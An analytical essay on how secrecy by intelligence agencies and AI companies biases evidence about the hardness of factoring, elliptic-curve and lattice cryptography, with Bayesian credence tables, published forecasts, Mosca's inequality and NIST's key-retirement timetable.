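Three earlier episodes show how badly outsiders can misjudge what an intelligence agency knows. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, described a system that was essentially RSA, four years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. GCHQ kept it secret until twenty years after RSA had become public. It would have said nothing whether or not it had anticipated RSA, so its silence had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave outsiders no evidence either way.

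The second episode concerns differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. They found that DES, the US standard cipher since 1977, resisted the attack surprisingly well, and that small changes to its internal tables would have made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained that the designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA they kept this secret, because the attack would have worked on many other ciphers.

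Critics had wondered for years whether the NSA had used those unexplained tables to hide a weakness in DES. They were right that the tables reflected secret knowledge but wrong about its purpose. An unexplained choice can thus be good evidence that an agency knows something but poor evidence of what it knows. The real problem with DES was its publicly known key length. The NSA had persuaded IBM to accept keys of only 56 bits, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in less than three days by trying them one after another.

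The third episode closely resembles the events of December 2026. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In August 2015, according to SMBlog, it reversed course and advised those who had not yet moved against "making a significant expenditure to do so", telling them to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. The NSA also removed P-256 from its list of approved algorithms but kept P-384 and 3072-bit RSA, which was puzzling because a 256-bit curve and a 3072-bit RSA key are officially equally secure.

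Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, the critics of "provable security", examined the theories about this announcement in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015). Some people suspected that the NSA could break elliptic curves, and others that it could break RSA or knew of unexpected progress towards a quantum computer. A more mundane possibility was that the agency was thinking mainly of its own government users and didn't want them to pay for two transitions in a row. As of 2026, the public evidence has not settled the matter.

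This history weakens Valsorda's reading of the list. P-256 had been missing from the NSA's approved algorithms for eleven years, so its absence in 2026 can't have been a response to what AI companies found that year. The NSA could have dropped it because of something it had found earlier by itself. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, given that they "have always existed", and answers that only people with access to classified information can say. The 2015 list is slightly more probable if the NSA knew of a problem with P-256 than if it didn't. But an agency that wanted one high level of security for all its systems would have dropped the smaller curve anyway.

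### How secrecy biases the record of failed attacks

The precedents concern governments, but since December 2026 the same problem has applied to AI companies. Anyone who reasons from failed attacks has to assume a successful attacker would probably have published. When people publish failures and withhold successes, the public record makes a problem look harder than it is, just as a drug can look better in medical journals than it is when companies don't publish disappointing trials.

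Suppose ten teams look for a practical attack, and each has a 10% chance of finding one if it exists. If they publish everything, the probability that all ten report failure is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, when an attack exists and 100% when it doesn't. Ten reported failures then lower a 50% credence that an attack exists to 26%. Now suppose that a team that succeeds withholds its attack nine times out of ten. The probability that nobody publishes an attack is then 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, even if one exists, and the credence falls only to 47%. Outsiders might read nine or ten papers about failed attacks in both cases, so a reader who wrongly assumes that successes would be published will be far too confident that the problem is hard.

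A reader who knows how many teams were searching can infer more from silence. If ten teams began and only eight have reported failure, the other two may have succeeded. Aaronson faced a small version of this problem in November. He normally answers every question from his readers, so declining to answer one about RSA would have revealed something. An organisation that wants to keep its successes secret therefore has to keep its failures secret too, as intelligence agencies usually do. This policy also withholds evidence that a problem is hard. For example, cryptographers would very much like to know if an AI company had searched for a factoring algorithm for a year and found nothing.

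Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and he thinks they would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Most of the detailed public analysis has therefore come from people who haven't seen the discoveries. When a cryptographer who might have been briefed says nothing, outsiders can't tell from the silence whether there is something to worry about.

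Without the details, outsiders also can't tell how fast the search has become. When Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, it disclosed how much time and money the work took, which gave outsiders some idea of how much AI had increased the chance of finding an attack if one exists. For the new weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI have published neither their methods nor the exact dates. Outsiders know that two companies succeeded, but not how many attempts failed first or whether both found the same weakness. If they did, other capable laboratories could probably find it too, and secrecy would protect users only briefly.

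If, as reported, Anthropic stopped this research in October and Google in November, the absence of a published attack from either company in the following months is almost no evidence about whether one exists. Someone using the model of the search should not count those months as rapid AI-assisted search that found nothing. If the NSA also gets a first look at future findings, it may let companies publish failures and impractical attacks more readily than dangerous ones. The number of published failures would then partly reflect the agency's choices, so each one should lower the credence in a practical attack by less than a similar failure did before 2026.

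## What evidence would change the estimate

Secrecy makes some kinds of evidence less useful, but many other observations could change an estimate of how hard factoring and discrete logarithms are. Each would affect some beliefs more than others. The tables below track three beliefs about classical methods: that a polynomial-time algorithm exists ("fast"), that an attack exists that works at deployed key sizes ("practical"), and that somebody already has such an attack ("found").

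### From rumours to factors

The first table starts with an imaginary reader's credences in early autumn 2026, which are 50%, 15% and 2% for factoring and 40%, 20% and 3% for elliptic curves. "Fast" is lower for curves because nobody has managed to adapt index calculus to them, and "practical" is higher because their keys are so short. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, an algorithm that takes b¹⁰ steps on a b-bit key would break a 256-bit curve in two weeks but would need 41 million years for a 2048-bit RSA key. The reader also gives a practical attack, if one exists, an 80% chance of running in polynomial time for factoring and a 90% chance for curves.

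Each row gives the reader's credences after one observation about the problem. All the inputs are invented, so the pattern matters more than the figures.

| Observation | Factoring: fast | Factoring: practical | Factoring: found | Curves: fast | Curves: practical | Curves: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 15% | 2% | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| Anonymous rumour | 50% | 15% | 2% | 40% | 20% | 3% |
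| Named expert's report | 51% | 18% | 6% | 43% | 25% | 8% |
| Official warning | 58% | 38% | 29% | 58% | 49% | 38% |
| Costly action by informed parties | 65% | 57% | 51% | 70% | 68% | 61% |
| Published algorithm, unchecked | 60% | 17% | 2% | 52% | 25% | 4% |
| Checked proof of a polynomial-time algorithm | 100% | 24% | 3% | 100% | 45% | 7% |
| Solution to an open full-size challenge | 79% | 96% | 95% | 88% | 97% | 97% |

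Rumours, reports, warnings and costly actions are evidence mainly about whether somebody has found an attack. They raise the other credences only because an attack must exist for somebody to have found it. In the table, their likelihood ratios for "found" are 1.05, 3, 20 and 50 respectively.

The ratio of 20 applies only if the officials name the problem and call the attack practical. The warnings of December 2026 did neither, so a reader who accepts that companies found a weakness still has to decide where it probably lies. If the reader gives 60% to curves alone, 10% to factoring alone, 20% to both and 10% to something else, the chance of a new weakness is 80% for curves and 30% for factoring. The chance of a practical attack is lower for both. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report of 3 December that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery,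 but the quotation doesn't include how they knew of it, so this may not be independent evidence.

A ratio of 50 for costly action would fit a drastic step, such as several briefed companies revoking their own RSA keys overnight. Finishing a planned replacement a few years early, as Anthropic and OpenAI intend to do, might justify a ratio of 2.

A published algorithm would mainly change a different belief, "fast". The table assumes that a serious specialist claims a polynomial-time method and that such claims are right 20% of the time, which raises "fast" from 50% to 60% for factoring and hardly changes the rest. Such a claim can also be refuted quickly. Simon's August 2026 quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem would have threatened some lattice systems if correct. fprox's post reporting it, *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, now has "update: No!" in its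 title and links to the Lean refutation. A checked refutation should outweigh an unchecked algorithm unless the refutation's formal statement is wrong.

A checked proof of a fast algorithm makes "fast" certain but raises "practical" for factoring only from 15% to 24%, since the algorithm may be too slow at real key sizes. If the proof gave explicit numbers, readers could calculate the time for a 2048-bit key. America 2.0 uses a single four-step scale for RSA, from "low" through "mixed" and "credible" to "confirmed". A method counts as "credible" if outside cryptographers have checked it, so a correct but impractical algorithm could get the same rating as a repeatable attack on a substantial key. Three separate ratings would distinguish these cases.

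For factoring, the strongest evidence on the list would be the factors of RSA-2048, a number from the RSA contest. They would not prove that a classical attack exists, because they could have leaked when the number was made or come from a secret quantum computer. The table therefore uses a ratio of 1,000, lower than the 30,000 for a freshly generated number. The credence in "fast" reaches only 79%, because a practical method need not run in polynomial time. The equivalent test for elliptic curves is a discrete logarithm on P-256 for a point hashed from a public text. Solving one challenge would raise the credences for the other problem much less, especially if a factoring method relied on splitting integers into small primes.

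### Evidence that the problems are hard

Evidence for hardness can be treated in the same way, with the same starting credences.

| Observation | Factoring: fast | Factoring: practical | Factoring: found | Curves: fast | Curves: practical | Curves: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that one family of attacks must fail | 48% | 14% | 2% | 38% | 19% | 3% |
| Five years of disclosed AI search without success | 47% | 6% | 0.8% | 33% | 8% | 1% |
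| Lower bound that excludes polynomial time | 0% | 6% | 0.8% | 0% | 3% | 0.5% |

The first row assumes that the family accounted for a tenth of the reader's credence in each kind of attack. Most real families warrant a smaller share, as did the polynomial method that Breuillard and Varjú studied.

The second row uses the search model with h = 2% and AI systems that search ten times as fast as people did. This lowers the "practical" estimate for factoring as much as the lower bound does. It barely changes the "fast" estimate, because people looking for a usable attack could easily miss a galactic algorithm.

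A lower bound that rules out a fast algorithm would still leave some chance of a practical attack, since even an exponential-time method can be quick enough at 2048 bits. A theorem with a large concrete bound for the key sizes in use would bring the probability of one close to zero too.

So far, hardly anyone has disclosed failed AI searches in enough detail to use in such a calculation. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* sets AI systems the task of factoring products of two primes faster than any one of three standard methods, in the range where that method is best. The required margin is wide enough that a success would very likely mean a breakthrough, though the test could reject a smaller improvement. The problem was still unsolved in June 2026, which is mild evidence of hardness. The strength of that evidence depends on how many systems tried and for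 how long, which the "unsolved" label doesn't show.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

The papers Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 lowered trust in one kind of lattice cryptography and raised it in another. ML-KEM relies on a version of learning with errors, the problem Chen's algorithm was meant to solve. With 256 unknowns, an unstructured system needs a table of 65,536 unrelated coefficients. In a structured system, each row is the one above it shifted by one place with one sign changed, so the first row determines the whole table. ML-KEM and ML-DSA build their keys from a few tables of this kind. The pattern keeps keys short, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

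Anthropic's quantum algorithm does use it. If each table has n rows and a number k, called the rank, measures how many tables the system combines, the running time is roughly

n^(p(k) · log n),

where p is a polynomial. For a fixed rank this is quasipolynomial. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its view on the same day as the papers.

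CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". CIRG used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already infeasible.

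The growth rate alone doesn't show this. With n = 256 and base-2 logarithms, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴. If the whole cost came from a constant multiplying that exponent, the constant would be at least 15, and it would have to fall to 2 for the attack to take 2¹²⁸ operations. The standards also reach higher security levels by raising k while n stays at 256, whereas the speed-up applies as n increases. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, standardized lattice systems use only n = 256, 512 or 1024, far below the sizes at which the attack would help.

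Cryptographers nevertheless trust structured lattices somewhat less, because they now know that a quantum algorithm can exploit the pattern in the tables. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It also mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and take slightly less than exponential time. Anthropic became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards.

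Unstructured lattices gained credibility because Anthropic looked for better classical and quantum attacks on mainstream unstructured systems and reported finding none, and because three of its other papers strengthened the theory behind these systems. CIRG counts this as "meaningful evidence" for their security.

Suppose a reader gave a 20% chance that a practical quantum attack on structured lattices exists and 15% for unstructured ones. (The second figure can't be higher, because an attack on unstructured lattices also works on structured ones.) If a galactic attack is twice as likely to turn up when a practical one exists, finding one raises the 20% to 33%. If Anthropic's search had a one-in-five chance of finding a practical attack on unstructured lattices if one existed, its failure lowers the 15% to 12%. Valsorda is somewhat reassured even about the structured standards, since the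 papers suggest that AI companies are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best they have found. That argument holds only if the companies disclose their successes. It is stronger for classical attacks on lattices, where Anthropic said outright that it had made no progress.

Aaronson went further on the same day, writing that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and that some of the main post-quantum systems are "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, and had long wondered why NIST didn't from the start accept the larger keys they require. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the current standards, at the highest security level each application can support.

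Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "hard": Aaronson means that no efficient algorithm exists as n grows, while CIRG is asking about keys in use. Aaronson saw no imminent danger either, so they differ more on how much the attack is likely to improve. He is right that researchers often reduce large constants, but at n = 256 a modest reduction would not be enough. He was writing before the paper came out, whereas several of CIRG's members had studied the results for two weeks. CIRG's estimate deserves more weight for the next few years, though Aaronson's warning matters more for data that must stay secret for decades.

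Like the attack on HAWK, this suggests that AI is speeding up the search for attacks, but none of it is direct evidence about factoring or elliptic curves on ordinary computers.

### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts about 2048-bit RSA concern quantum computers. The longest-running series is Mosca and Piani's annual expert survey. Its *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* came out in March 2026. In April, Bernstein (2026) repeated an estimate from 2023 slides. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question on when a quantum computer will first factor any of the RSA challenge numbers (*When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm*) and another on when breaking a 2048-bit key by any method will cost less than $1000 (*When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key*, 2020). Two play-money markets, *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2030?*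 and *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2040?*, also allow any method.

| Event | Forecast | Method and date |
|---|---|---|
| A quantum computer can factor a 2048-bit RSA number within 24 hours | 28–49% within 10 years, 51–70% within 15 | Survey of 26 experts, published March 2026 |
| A quantum computer breaks RSA-2048 | 50% by 2029 in secret, 50% by 2032 in public | One cryptographer's estimate, 2023 |
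| A quantum computer factors any RSA challenge number | July 2034 | 134 online forecasters, June 2026 |
| Breaking a 2048-bit RSA key costs under $1,000 | November 2043 | 42 online forecasters, September 2025 |
| Someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048 | 13% before 2030, 26% before 2040 | Play-money markets, July and August 2025 |

The expert survey gives ranges because its broad answer categories can be read pessimistically or optimistically. Ivezic (2026) points out that the middle category runs from 30% to 70%, so the average can shift noticeably if two or three people change their answers. The number of respondents had fallen from 37 in 2023 to 26, and none of the 26 was based in China. The ten-year figures had risen from 14–34% the year before, but with so few respondents, part of the rise may be chance.

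The two markets' estimates look odd together. They give a 13% chance of a published factorization before 2030 and a 26% chance before 2040, which implies only a 15% chance in the 2030s if none is published earlier. That is barely higher than the 13% for the four and a half years before 2030, although quantum computers should be far better in the 2030s. The markets use play money, so traders have little reason to correct such mistakes.

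The dates in these forecasts may be too late for elliptic curves. Shaw, chief analyst at the quantum research firm GQI, argues that recent advances expose 256-bit curves to quantum computers much earlier than RSA-2048. Ivezic estimates that breaking elliptic curves takes roughly half as many qubits as breaking RSA at comparable security levels.

None of the forecasts in the table covers whether a classical polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists or when someone will publish one. The nearest published figure is the 35% of respondents in Gasarch's 2019 poll who thought factoring was in P. This is a share of votes and includes people who were barely more than half sure. All the forecasts predate the official warnings of December 2026, so anyone using them for a decision should adjust them first.

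### Why replacement need not wait

Hurst and Valsorda disagree about whether the NSA was hinting at an attack on 256-bit curves. Hurst says nobody needs to settle this to know what to do, and a simple calculation of expected loss shows why.

Suppose a company has to replace its RSA and elliptic-curve keys and can finish at the end of either 2028 or 2033. Finishing early costs an extra $200,000 in overtime and urgent contracts. Hurrying also brings a 2% chance of a $5 million mistake, which adds an expected cost of $100,000. If someone attacks the old keys in the five years between those dates, the company loses $30 million.

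Finishing early therefore costs $300,000 more, while waiting has an expected cost of $30 million times the probability of an attack. The two are equal at a probability of 1%. The company should finish early if the probability is 3%, because waiting then has an expected cost of $900,000, but should wait if it is 0.5%, which lowers that cost to $150,000. A manager who puts the probability at 3% should make the same decision as one who puts it at 40%. With h = 2%, the search model gives a probability of about 2.6% that someone will find and publish a classical attack on RSA within five years, before counting quantum computers, secret attacks or faster AI search.

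The answer depends on how much an attack would cost the victim. A small shop that would lose at most $100,000 has no reason to spend $300,000 to move faster. Ryan gives a similar warning to users of the new lattice standards. He thinks a mistake in a rushed change of keys is a greater risk to them than Anthropic's attack.

Waiting is riskier for encryption, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Under Mosca's inequality, data is at risk if x + y > z, where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the system and z the years until an attack exists. If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, replacement takes three and an attack arrives in 15, then x + y is 23, which exceeds 15. Records sent just before the replacement would be readable for the last eight of their 20 years. Signatures are less urgent in this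 respect, since an attacker can't use a future method to log in to a computer today. But Valsorda points out that a system which checks signatures is secure only once it has stopped trusting every vulnerable key, and that can take years.

### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

Moving early is also risky, because the replacement may be weaker than the system it replaces. Anyone who had switched from elliptic curves to SIKE alone in early 2022 would have had no security by August. A hybrid key exchange guards against this. Both parties run an old exchange and a new one, then hash the two resulting secrets into a single key, so an eavesdropper has to break both exchanges.

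If the chance of a break within ten years is 10% for the old system and 5% for the new one, and the breaks are independent, the hybrid has a 0.5% chance of failing. But the breaks may not be independent. If there is a 2% chance that one advance, such as a much more capable AI mathematician, breaks both systems, the hybrid's risk is at least 2%.

A large quantum computer would break the Curve25519 part of a hybrid with ML-KEM, and a classical attack might too if Valsorda is right. ML-KEM would then be protecting the connection alone. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematics, and asks NIST to standardize a wider variety of systems, even less efficient ones. Otto notes that NIST has already chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

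CIRG also recommends designing systems so that operators can replace an algorithm quickly, a property engineers call agility. This reduces y in Mosca's inequality. If the hospital could switch in a month instead of three years, it could wait longer for good evidence and would have less traffic at risk. Agility can't protect messages already recorded, and it does little for a satellite or a pacemaker whose software nobody can update. A system that still accepts its old algorithms may also let an attacker make a connection use the weakest one. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists final guidance on agility from June 2026.

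Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and change after new discoveries, and she opposes slowing the research. Her company sells homomorphic encryption, which usually relies on structured lattices, so she has a financial interest in people continuing to trust them. Her argument for research still holds, because a search that nobody carries out provides no evidence. CIRG asks AI companies to go further and publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Outsiders could then use these figures to estimate h instead of making up a value.

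### NIST's retirement dates

The US timetable for retiring both kinds of key predates the discoveries of 2026. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, proposed it for NIST in November 2024. The table that *NIST's Roadmap* reproduces divides keys by security level:

| Security level | Examples | Deprecated after | Disallowed after |
|---|---|---|---|
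| 112 bits | 2048-bit RSA, 224-bit curves | 2030 | 2035 |
| 128 bits or more | 3072-bit RSA, P-256, Curve25519 | – | 2035 |

Encryption Consulting explains that organisations may still use a deprecated algorithm with restrictions, but systems that follow NIST's rules cannot use a disallowed one at all. The company wrongly puts P-256 in the 112-bit group, which would bring the curve's first deadline forward by five years. NIST's document setting these deadlines was still a draft in August 2026, though the White House budget office had already told federal agencies to plan around it and finish the transition by 2035. In December NIST promised to move faster.

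The draft would restrict 2048-bit RSA five years before 256-bit curves, because its schedule is based on the best classical attacks known in 2024. Valsorda's reading of the NSA's advice and Shaw's analysis of quantum attacks both suggest replacing the curves first.
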